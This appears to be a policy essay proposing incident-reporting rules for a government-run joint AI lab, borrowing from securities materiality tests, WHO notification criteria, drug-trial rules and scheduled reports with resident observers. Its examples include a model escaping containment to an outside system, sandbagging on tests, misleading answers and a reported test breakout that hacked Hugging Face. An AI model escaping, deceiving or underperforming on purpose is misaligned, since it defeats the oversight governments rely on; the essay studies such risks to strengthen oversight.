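A company knows the day on which it signed an agreement, so it only has to judge whether the agreement is important enough to report. When an asset may have lost value, the company also has to judge whether the loss has happened. A joint lab's list of triggers could make the same distinction between a training run that starts on a known day and a safety problem that emerges slowly from test results.

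The SEC recognised that managers might make these decisions honestly but late. New England Biz Law Update (2004) lists seven items with limited protection, including material agreements, asset losses and warnings that investors should not rely on earlier accounts. For these items, a missed deadline does not by itself make the company liable under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule or take away its right to use a shorter form when it sells new securities. The protection does not extend to false statements.

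### Cyber incidents and a clock that management starts

Item 1.05, which the SEC (2023) created for cyber incidents, is the part of Form 8-K closest to a safety trigger. Some companies already disclosed material incidents before the rule, but in varying detail. The item now requires a company to describe a material incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact.

Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* emphasises that the four business days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from the incident's discovery. To stop companies from postponing that decision, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay after discovery", but sets no fixed time limit. The proposed version, which also had no fixed limit, used the phrase "as soon as reasonably practicable", according to a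 comparison by the law firm Debevoise (2023).

Suppose a company discovered a break-in on Monday 14 September 2026 and decided on Friday 2 October that it was material. Its notice would be due on Thursday 8 October, 24 days after the discovery. Had the clock run from discovery, the notice would have been due on Friday 18 September. Investigators may have needed the extra weeks to learn what the intruder took, but the company could have met its four-business-day deadline and still left investors uninformed for more than three weeks.

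Other parts of the item make early reporting easier. A company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and if it lacks some of the required information, it files an amendment within four business days of obtaining it, according to the rule's text as reproduced by Holland & Knight (2023). River Financial filed its first notice on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells access to SEC filings. A joint lab could likewise send a short first notice and add to it later. But it would do better to count the deadline from discovery, because its governments may need to act before the investigation ends.

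The SEC also gave late cyber notices limited protection. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity*, the SEC refused a further safe harbour for the materiality decision itself, reasoning that a company could show good faith by following its normal internal practices. This works only if those practices are sound, and a new joint lab would have no normal practices to follow.

### What companies did with the choice

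Many companies at first filed under Item 1.05 as a precaution, without having decided that their incident was material. According to Data Protection Report's *SEC final rule on reporting material cybersecurity incidents*, SEC officials said in April 2024 that such "cover yourself 8-Ks" could be counterproductive. If companies file every notice under the heading for material incidents, readers cannot tell which incidents are material.

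On 21 May 2024 the director of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to keep mandatory and voluntary notices separate, and to use the voluntary Item 8.01 for incidents they had not found material. A company that does so must still decide whether the incident is material (Gerding 2024, *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*). Otherwise, it could use an early voluntary notice to avoid the mandatory one.

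The filings changed quickly. Debevoise (2025) counted six companies that disclosed cyber incidents under Item 8.01 in 2024 before the statement and 28 after it. The second period was longer, but the monthly rate rose from about 1.3 to about 3.8. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, attributes the shift to the SEC's guidance.

Debevoise found that of the 26 companies that had filed under the mandatory item, only seven identified a material impact in their first notice. Two more did so in later amendments, and the other 17, about two thirds, had identified none. Some may have expected an impact that had not yet appeared. Even so, the figures suggest that managers who are unsure and worried about liability sometimes report too much. They also show that a single official statement can change how companies classify incidents, which is encouraging for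 a council that wants to guide its lab.

These counts cannot show how many important incidents went unreported. They include only companies that filed something, and nobody outside a company sees the incidents it judged unimportant and kept to itself. A council that looked only at the reports it received would likewise not know how many important incidents at the lab went unreported.

### Whether managers sit on bad news

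The better-known *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) looks for missing disclosures indirectly. It compares how share prices reacted to good and bad news in companies' dividend changes and earnings forecasts. If managers release good news early but hold back bad news, investors will already know some of the good news by the day of the announcement, so share prices will react more strongly to the bad news.

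Suppose two companies each have three pieces of news, each worth 2% of the share price. The first company's news is good, and two pieces leak before the announcement, so its price rises by only 2% on the day. The second company's news is bad, and its managers hold all of it back until the announcement, so its price falls by 6% that day. Kothari and colleagues found that share prices do react more to bad news than to good, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

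The study infers the delay from prices, without observing when managers learned the news. Part of the asymmetry could have other causes, such as companies' bad news tending to be more serious than their good news. The study also covers financial results, which managers understand far better than a strange test result. But it found signs of delay even in listed companies, whose managers face lawsuits and a falling share price if investors catch them hiding something. A joint lab's management could face much weaker pressure to disclose.

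### More discretion in the United States

The SEC has been moving further towards management's judgement. *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* describes how Paul Atkins, chairman since April 2025, wants to base company disclosure on materiality and has ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure requirements. The *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, published by the SEC, calls for the end of Item 1.05. LexBlog reports that the future of the cyber rules is uncertain because of Atkins's appointment, a new majority on the commission and efforts to rescind the rules. Item 1.05's four-day duty was still in force in mid-September 2026.

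In May 2026 the SEC also proposed to let companies replace quarterly reports with twice-yearly ones. Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues (2026) note that Form 8-K would remain. The SEC had not adopted the change by 1 September, but Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) described adoption as widely expected despite considerable opposition. With longer gaps between regular reports, investors would depend more on event notices and on the judgement behind them. A joint lab's council would likewise depend more on both if the lab made regular reports less often.

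Even regulators who favour judgement find numerical thresholds convenient for things that people can count. On 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed to make disclosure of executive pay "more principles-based and materiality-driven", partly by dropping a list of 15 example topics that companies can discuss. But it would keep a numerical threshold for disclosing executives' perks, raising it from $10,000 to $150,000.

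SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) calls for a framework in which companies assess their own disclosure duties under "longstanding materiality standards". It argues that the SEC's separate requirement to describe cyber risk management gives one type of risk too much weight and exposes operational details. The argument may be right, but it comes from those who would have to report, as does most of the support for ending non-emergency notices from nuclear reactors. The American proposals, whose stated aims include cutting companies' costs, are not evidence that recipients learn more when management has more discretion.

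### Europe's duty to disclose as soon as possible

Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible", without Form 8-K's four-day period or list of items. Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to have a significant effect on the company's share price. The regulation treats information as likely to have that effect if a reasonable investor would probably use it in making a decision.

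A company may delay publication if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the information does not conflict with its latest public statement on the same matter. The third condition applies from 5 June 2026 and replaces a requirement that the delay not be likely to mislead the public. The company must also tell its regulator about the delay once it publishes.

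The amended condition would suit a joint lab well. If management had told governments that a model could not do something and then found that it could, management would have no right to delay notifying them.

Another change that took effect in June 2026 would suit a joint lab badly. Companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps in a drawn-out process, only the final event, and they keep the earlier steps confidential until then. Previously, a company had to publish such a step if it was itself inside information, or meet the conditions for delay. The EU's Court of Justice had held in *Geltl v Daimler* (2012) that a step could qualify. In that case, the head of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler discussed leaving early with the chairman of its supervisory board in May 2005, but the company announced his departure only in late July.

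For a merger, disclosing only the final event avoids a stream of announcements about talks that may fail. For an AI lab, the intermediate steps are when governments can still act. If management treated a postponed safety review as one step in a training programme whose final event was a finished model, the council would learn of the postponement only after the training run.

*Geltl* also differs from *Basic* on remote risks. The European court held that a future event counts only if it has a realistic prospect of happening, and that a larger effect on the share price does not lower this requirement. A 1% chance of a disaster would probably fail that test, however severe the disaster. The American approach would better serve governments that want early warning of unlikely but catastrophic events, even though it depends on management's estimates.

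### Where a joint lab differs from a company

The reasonable investor test is easier to apply because investors broadly share an interest in the value of the company's shares. If a hidden fault costs the company $100 million, it hurts every shareholder in proportion to their stake. Member governments have no such common measure. The government hosting the data centre may care most about an accident on the site, while another worries about software that runs its power grid and a third about falling behind in AI. A test built around the average member would miss a fact that is trivial to seven members but urgent for the eighth.

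A test based on what matters to investors also leaves out much of what governments want to know. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a US company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to publish it if the behaviour does not affect investors, consumers or private data. A joint lab that copied the materiality test would keep this gap unless its rules judged materiality by what matters to member governments instead.

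Enforcement also differs. Shareholders brought the suits in *TSC* and *Basic*, and later court decisions have given "material" much of its meaning. A joint lab might be immune from such suits, and it has no share price that would fall on bad news. Unless its founding agreement provided another means of enforcement, such as an arbitrator or an auditor with access to the lab's records, management alone would decide what counted as "important".

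In other respects, a joint lab could demand more than securities law does. The Supreme Court rejected the word "might" because managers afraid of lawsuits would flood ordinary shareholders with trivia. A lab with eight members would report to eight governments, which can employ specialists and ask questions. A confidential notice to them cannot set off a rush to sell shares. Governments could therefore accept a lower threshold than investors do, at least for a short first notice, although a council with few staff would still have to pick out the serious reports.

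### A "reasonable member government" test

A version for a joint lab might read:

> Management must inform every member government of any fact about the lab's models, safety or plans that at least one reasonable member government would probably consider important in deciding how to vote, whether to stop work or how to protect its people. The first notice is due within 72 hours after any employee raises the fact with a manager, and before management carries out any change to an approved plan. Management must report when in doubt and record its reasons whenever it decides not to report.

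"At least one" allows for differences between governments, while "reasonable" excludes a member that wants to be told about every new employee. The three decisions in the first sentence replace the investor's decision to buy, sell or vote. Letting employees start the clock prevents management from delaying it as Item 1.05 allows, although a worried employee still has to speak up. The final sentence treats doubt as the Supreme Court does and gives auditors a register of unreported facts to examine, but the register won't help them with facts that nobody recorded.

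In the invented week, the new model's time horizon came out at double the forecast. Management would almost certainly have to report this before a vote on the next training run. The wide uncertainty range does not remove the duty, because governments can weigh an uncertain estimate as well as investors can weigh merger talks. Management would have its best argument for silence if the last four models had also come out at double their forecasts. It could then say that a fifth such result added nothing new to the "total mix" of information governments already had. A fixed trigger would still require a report, which would show the council that the forecasts were not improving.

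The model that reached an outside computer system did no damage, so a company might well decide that the incident was immaterial to its investors. A member government would consider it material, because the escape shows that the lab's containment can fail. If the outside system was in a member's territory, that government would have another reason to want to know. A test based on what matters to member governments therefore covers this incident as clearly as a fixed trigger would.

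Whether the lab must report the unexplained safety result depends on the probability that it has a serious cause. In the earlier calculation, the lab has to report at 1% but not at 0.1%. The instruction to report in cases of doubt should settle the matter if staff disagree, but not if they have all accepted the lower figure. This event was also the hardest to cover with a fixed list. The materiality test at least allows a tester to raise a result that only seems wrong, and it requires management to write down why it chose not to report.

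Postponing the six-week safety review until after the training run would matter to any government that had relied on the review when it approved the run, so the test requires a notice before the run starts. But this is the event that management is most likely to misjudge, because the reasons that presumably convinced people to postpone the review would also make the change look unimportant to them. The lower court in *TSC* complained that National "sat on both sides of the table", and the director would be in a similar position here. The lab could give the decision on plan changes to its head of safety, but the problem would remain if that person had agreed to the postponement.

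## The case for combining a fixed list with a general test

A fixed list covers only the events its drafters foresaw, and a materiality test relies on a director who may have reasons to stay silent. Supporters of a combined approach want a joint lab to always report a few kinds of events without discussion, such as the theft of a model's weights. For any other worrying event, staff would answer a short set of written questions, and the lab would have to report the event if enough answers were "yes".

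The four questions act as a general clause, but they are harder to manipulate than a single judgement of importance. Management has to record an answer to each question, and an auditor can check each answer against the lab's logs. If any two "yes" answers require a report, an event that should get four would go unreported only if management answered at least three questions wrongly.

Public health has combined a fixed list with a general test since 2007. The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about health threats that could cross borders. The previous version covered only three diseases, as *Global Public Health Security* explains, so it did not cover SARS when that disease appeared. Countries that report an outbreak risk losing trade and tourism, so, like a lab director, they have a motive to stay silent. However, governments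 report to an international organisation under the Regulations, whereas a joint lab would report to governments.

### How Annex 2 works

The test is in Annex 2 of the Regulations. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current text, under which a country takes these steps:

1. It checks whether the event is a case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. A single case of any of these requires notification.
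2. For any other event of potential international concern, it answers four questions. A second list, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, names diseases that must always go through the questions.
3. The questions are whether the event's impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.
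4. Two "yes" answers require notification. With fewer, the country does not notify WHO yet, but reassesses the event when it learns more.

The fixed list applies the same test with two questions already answered "yes", because Annex 2 treats a case of any of the four diseases as unusual or unexpected and as potentially serious.

The questions cover much more than disease. By December 2011 the United States had reported 24 events, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half were associated with influenza, but the others included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill, neither of which would be on a list of diseases. The questions also cover some near misses, since the guidance allows a "serious" answer when few or no people have yet fallen ill.

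The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* describes two time limits, 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. The 48-hour limit is weaker because it appears in an annex on the capacities that countries must develop, while the duty to notify is in Article 6, where the 24 hours start only after the assessment. A WHO (2023) compilation of proposed amendments shows that India, New Zealand, the United States, Russia and Malaysia wanted a 48-hour limit in Article 6 itself, but the adopted text left it out. A slow assessment can therefore delay a notification without breaking the 24-hour limit, much as a company can delay notice of a cyber incident by being slow to decide whether it is material.

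Two other provisions help when the facts are unclear. A country with too little information to answer the questions should still keep WHO advised. UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, for example, allows the UK's office to discuss a strongly suspected case of a listed disease before a laboratory confirms it. If WHO asks about an event it heard of from another source, the country must reply within 24 hours with the information it has.

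The 2024 amendments kept the four questions, the list of four diseases, the two-yes rule and the time limits. They changed "may" to "should" in the provision on keeping WHO advised. They also added clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared, to the events that governments must assess using the four questions. The amended text has applied since 19 September 2025, and WHO lists 182 of the 196 countries as bound by it. Governments kept the basic design after a pandemic, which suggests they find it workable, though it may only show how hard it is for so many countries to agree on a replacement.

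### Whether people give the same answers

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested the questions on the people who use them. They sent ten invented events to the national offices responsible for notifying WHO, and 142 offices replied. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them gave it.

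The experts considered five of the events notifiable, and between 76% and 91% of the offices agreed on each. For the four events the experts considered not notifiable, between 42% and 60% agreed. The experts could not decide whether the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, was notifiable. The typical office correctly reported four of the five notifiable events but correctly held back only two of the four that were not. So the questions worked much better for recognising serious events than for screening out minor ones.

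Offices agreed on obvious cases, such as whether heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was serious, because nobody had defined how large a rise had to be to count. They also disagreed about whether an infection resistant to every antibiotic was unexpected, because scientists had long predicted such resistance but this form was still rare. A joint lab would face the same argument over a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. Researchers have predicted this behavior for years, but it would still be news to a council.

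Many offices did not apply the two-yes rule strictly, and 64% made at least one decision that contradicted their own answers. Across nine of the events, offices answered "yes" at least twice in 71% of cases but called the event notifiable in only 66%. When asked for their personal opinion, they considered it notifiable in 62%. The questions seem to have led people to report slightly more than they would have by instinct. Applying the rule strictly would have produced more unnecessary reports without significantly improving recognition of the events that mattered. This supports allowing some discretion, but the offices were judging invented events and had nothing to lose by reporting them.

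In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues later tested the four questions on 175 real disease events. An investigator applied the questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The questions identified 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of concern, but also 80 of the 129 others.

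Suppose a joint lab used questions this accurate to assess 100 events a year, five of which mattered. It would report nearly all of those five, along with about 59 of the other 95. That is little more than one report a week, which even a small council staff could read. If the lab assessed every odd test result, for a total of 1,000 events a year, it would send more than 600 reports, and the important ones would be easy to overlook. In practice, staff would probably first discard the most trivial events, as Edelstein and colleagues expect national offices to do.

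Accuracy varied widely between questions. The investigator's answer matched the experts' judgment in hindsight in 96% of cases on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but in only 58% on whether an event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious. Edelstein and colleagues therefore recommend tightening those last two questions if WHO starts to receive too many reports. They would be the natural ones for a joint lab to tighten first, because AI has far fewer agreed terms for harm than medicine does.

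### Whether countries report on time

A good test is of little use if notifications arrive late. In a 2019 survey of 121 national offices, 69% said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*). By their own account, more than a quarter usually missed the 24-hour limit.

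Records of actual outbreaks show a similar pattern. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) uses notification dates for 232 outbreaks. The median delay between national authorities learning of an outbreak and WHO receiving notice was three days, equal to the two time limits combined. The delay rose from one day in 2017 to four in 2019, even as the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days to four. Some of these outbreaks may not have been notifiable under Annex 2, so the figures do not measure the rate of violations.

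The questions do not seem to cause most of the delay. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012), Anema, Druyts and colleagues found that 95% of offices considered Annex 2 usually or always useful and 89% thought the 24-hour limit reasonable. But 40% needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before notifying WHO. In the 2019 survey, more than a third still needed clearance from officials elsewhere in government, and about half said that concern about how WHO would use the information affected when they notified.

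The problem persists. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting. Economic and reputational worries also discouraged reports. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, but better official data are scarce. At the 79th World Health Assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for more information on how often countries fail to answer WHO's requests within 24 hours.

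In a joint lab, whoever answers the questions should also have the authority to send the report. If the head of testing first needs approval from the director, the legal team and the host government, a report due within 24 hours can easily take a week.

### Measuring surprise against a filed document

Because people disagree about what is unexpected, a rule can define the word by reference to a document, as US rules for drug trials do. The company running a trial prepares an investigator's brochure, which tells the doctors involved what is known about the drug and its risks. Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 312.32, a reaction is unexpected if the brochure does not list it, even if many doctors expected it.

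A company must report a serious and unexpected reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the company determines that the reaction qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the deadline is seven days after the company first receives the information, even if it has not finished its analysis.

Similar ideas have appeared in AI policy. In October 2024 the US Commerce Department was considering a rule under which developers would report their activities and plans each quarter. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a submission from the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed that developers also report "unforeseen" behaviour within a week, defined as dangerous abilities that nobody would reasonably expect from the activities in the filed plan. Chaudhry also wanted developers to hand over anomalous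 test results and raw data, because testers sometimes leave out a strange result as a one-off and averages can hide the extreme results that matter most.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, goes further and proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This would be a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. It would divide a broad claim, such as that the model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk, into narrower claims with evidence for each. Any event that weakens one of these claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

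For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cyber expertise to intercept communications at critical infrastructure. If the developer then found that the model had coached a user through such an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report the incident even if the attack failed. Ortega argues that staff can decide faster this way than by asking whether an event "could plausibly" lead to harm, because much of the thinking happens before anything goes wrong. The proposal covers models already released to the public, but Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally, as a joint lab would need to do.

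### When a filing makes nothing unexpected

This method's weakness is that the lab writes the document. No behaviour could contradict a filing that says a model "may behave unpredictably in some circumstances" or predicts a failure rate between 0% and 100%. Ortega acknowledges that developers could also reduce the number of reportable incidents by making as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, so that even an unforeseen attack would weaken at least one of them.

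The drug-trial rule has more detailed protections against vague filings. A reaction still counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the brochure's description. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. A reaction also counts as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as something similar drugs cause. The company must also report any clinically important increase in how often a listed serious reaction occurs.

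A joint lab could adopt all of these rules. If it had warned only that a model "may try to leave the test environment", a successful escape would still count as unexpected. A general remark that frontier models often recognise tests would not cover a particular model unless the lab had predicted this for that model. If the lab had reported that a model gave misleading answers in 2% of test runs, it would have to report a rise to 8%, even though the behaviour was already on file.

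For test results, the filing can give numerical ranges, and the council can check whether they are too wide. If management says that each range has a 90% chance of containing the result, about 20 of every 200 results should fall outside their ranges. If only two do, the ranges were almost certainly too wide, unless the tests were so similar that their results tended to rise and fall together. The drawback is that even an honest filing would lead to about 20 reports of surprising results for every 200 tests. Using 99% ranges would reduce that to about two, but the council would miss many moderate surprises.

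Council approval is another safeguard, because member governments could reject a filing that made no testable claims or left out a major risk. They would need technical advisers who could recognise an evasive filing. Without them, the council might approve a range as wide as 0% to 50% and give it undeserved authority. The lab also needs to correct its filings as it learns, but a correction should apply only to later events. Otherwise, management could avoid reporting a surprising result by amending the filing after seeing it.

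Even a precise claim leaves some room for argument, because Ortega does not settle how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. Suppose a lab claims that a model breaks out of its test environment in fewer than one run in 1,000, and the model then escapes once in 300 runs. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of at least one escape in 300 runs would be 26%. One reader would say that any escape weakens the claim, and another that a single escape is compatible with it. For serious events, the lab could avoid this argument by reporting every occurrence, whatever rate it had claimed.

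### A four-question test for a joint lab

A version of Annex 2 for a joint lab might read:

> The lab must always report the theft of a model's weights, any connection by a model to an outside system without permission, and any death or serious injury linked to a model. For any other event that an employee raises as a concern, the head of testing must answer four questions: (1) Could the event cause serious harm, or could it do so if it happened again with a more capable model? (2) Does it fall outside a range, or contradict a claim or plan, in the filing that the council approved? (3) Could its effects soon reach people or computer systems outside the lab? (4) Would it probably change a decision that a member government has made or is about to make? Two "yes" answers require a report, and "don't know" counts as "yes". The answers are due within 48 hours after the employee raises the event,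 and the report is due within 24 hours after that.

The fourth question is based on the materiality test, but here a "yes" to it is only one of the two needed. Treating "don't know" as "yes" prevents the lab from using ignorance as a reason not to notify, though it will also produce more false alarms. A slow assessment breaks this rule, whereas it would not break Annex 2.

The table shows how two careful readers might apply the questions to the four events in the invented week. It assumes that the lab filed a range of 20 to 45 hours for the new model's time horizon and that the central estimate counts. Where the readers differ, reader A's answer comes first.

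| Event | Serious harm? | Outside the filing? | Effects outside the lab? | Changes a decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of 60 hours | Yes / No | Yes | No | Yes | Both report |
| Unexplained safety result | Don't know | Yes / No | No | Yes / No | Only A reports |
| Model reaches an outside system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes / No | Always reported |
| Safety review moved until after the run | Yes / No | Yes / No | No | Yes / No | Only A reports |

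The readers disagree about the time horizon because reader B does not consider a longer one harmful in itself. But both agree that the result is outside the filed range and matters for the next vote, so the lab has to report it. The lab also has to report that a model reached an outside system, because the fixed list covers such events. The questions would have led to a report even without the list.

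Whether the unexplained result triggers notification depends on the filing. Reader B notes that the score was within its range and contradicted nothing the lab had said. Reader A thinks a result nobody can explain undermines the whole safety argument. The lab could settle this by stating in its filing that staff can explain its safety test results. Any unexplained result would then contradict the filing, and since neither reader can rule out serious harm, both would have two "yes" answers. As with a fixed trigger, though, staff could still accept a weak explanation.

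The postponed safety review is harder to fix. If the approved plan does not say when the review must happen, reader B can answer "no" to every question. Specifying the order in the plan would give reader B only one "yes", which is not enough. The time limits do not suit this event either, because the training run could begin before the 72 hours end. Such changes still need their own item on the fixed list, with a report due in advance.

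A council could find such cases before they occur by running a small version of Haustein and colleagues' survey each year. Lab staff and government advisers would separately judge ten invented events. Where they disagreed, the council could clarify the question or add the event to the list.

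## The case for scheduled reports and resident observers instead of triggers

A fixed list, a materiality test and a set of questions all depend on someone inside the lab recognising that an event may be reportable, which sceptics of triggers think is too much to rely on. Before a government hears anything, a member of staff has to notice the event, see that a rule might cover it and raise it with the person who decides, who then has to send the report. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, only about two thirds of reportable events reach the governments. A monthly report is due whether or not anyone has raised a concern, and a resident observer may see things that staff miss or keep to themselves.

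The lab's silence is also easier to interpret when its reports have a due date. If a report due in March does not arrive, every member government knows that something is wrong.

Some dangerous changes are too gradual to count as events. Suppose human experts review 90% of the changes to a lab's training code in January, and the share falls by ten percentage points each month. By July they review only 30%, though no single month's drop looked alarming. A trigger would catch this only if its drafters had thought to set a minimum share, whereas a monthly report that included the figure would show the decline from the start.

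Recognising events may also become harder as AI does more of a lab's own research. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems.

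### Assessments that do not race a deadline

When a lab has to assess a model before releasing it, every day of testing can delay the release. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) attributes to METR the argument that periodic reports save time and reduce the pressure to rush. Staff who report on a fixed date can include whatever they have finished and leave the rest for the next report. The reports can also cover models the lab never releases.

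In a joint lab, a council vote on the next training run could create the same pressure as a product launch. But the council needs some results before it votes, even if a later assessment would be less rushed. Periodic reports can therefore cover routine testing, but tests that a decision depends on still need their own deadline.

Arnold and Llerena also warn about duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. Score-based triggers for a joint lab would have the same flaw, because a lab that never runs a test never gets a reportable score. A scheduled report with compulsory contents avoids this, since a skipped test would leave a visible gap in the report.

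### What the reports would contain

A monthly report could still consist of pleasant generalities. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose specific questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. They focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, creating training data or maintaining the developer's core systems. A model counts even if the public can use it too. The proposed disclosures fall into four categories:

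| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking, and their scores on tests of AI research skills |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the developer monitors the models, and how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards |
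| Governance | Which uses the developer prohibits, who has access, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour |

Most of these questions have an answer every month, even when nothing unusual has happened. But the categories do not cover budgets or training schedules, so a joint lab would have to add its current plan, with every change from the council-approved version marked.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days or whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. They consider a fixed schedule easier to enforce and verify. Reports triggered by changes could be more informative, but they rely on developers to monitor themselves. Charnock and colleagues leave "significant change" for others to define, but mention as one option any change that invalidates the developer's published safety case.

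Scheduled reports are hard to verify too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic for a lab whose next training run depends on the report's contents.

A related proposal by Chan and colleagues attracted attention partly because its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the earlier examples from nuclear power and securities law, the organisations that had to report mostly wanted to report less. Pachocki and Clark, by contrast, support new duties for companies like their own, though they may not speak for their employers.

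They are concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. They say policymakers "should consider requiring" companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Some indicators, such as how a company divides its research spending between people and computing power, would help estimate how likely an explosion is. Others, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of improvement in algorithms, would help detect its start. A further group, on human control, covers how companies decide to expand internal use of AI, how they oversee it and what incidents it has caused.

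As a stronger measure, Chan and colleagues say governments could require independent bodies to evaluate models before internal use, or place auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the lead author's research institute, is firmer and lists embedded auditors as a way to meet an urgent priority. The paper sets no reporting interval and does not specify what auditors could do if they found a problem. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse badly designed controls on AI research to slow down every company except one they favour.

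The idea has also reached US policy debates. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Like the other proposals, it targets companies, so a joint lab could use the same questions but would have to decide how its member governments receive the answers.

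### How long governments would wait

If events are spread evenly over time, the average event happens halfway between two reports, so governments would hear about it after around 15 days with monthly reports and 45 days with quarterly ones. If staff stopped collecting information two weeks before each report to write it up, the averages would rise to 29 and 59 days.

The table compares these schedules with a combined system. It assumes that triggers catch 70% of events and governments learn of these within three days, that the next scheduled report covers the rest, and that reports take no time to write.

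| System | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports | 45 days | 90 days |
| Monthly reports | 15 days | 30 days |
| Triggers and quarterly reports | 16 days | 90 days |
| Triggers and monthly reports | 7 days | 30 days |

Monthly reports alone would do about as well on average as quarterly reports with fairly good triggers, and their longest delay would be much shorter. This is a strong argument for reporting more often before spending years defining triggers. But the averages count all events equally, and a 15-day wait that matters little for a slow change in how staff use models would matter a great deal if model weights were stolen.

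Events are also unlikely to be spread evenly across a reporting period, because management chooses when to change a plan and could do so just after a report goes out.

Reports on a fixed schedule would work worst during the kind of acceleration that worries Chan and colleagues. They calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated, if the returns to research stay at the levels estimated from past data and nothing else slows it down. A quarterly report would then cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years. The council could tie the schedule to growth in effective compute, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, so that reports would come more often as research sped up.

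### Observers inside the lab

An observer does not have to wait until the end of the month to report a problem. Observers can also find problems that staff do not know about and so cannot report. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But Rein was there to look for weaknesses, and an observer who mainly attends meetings might have found none of them.

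Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be present throughout development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that external testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught earlier problems, such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does such work itself, but the point about timing holds.

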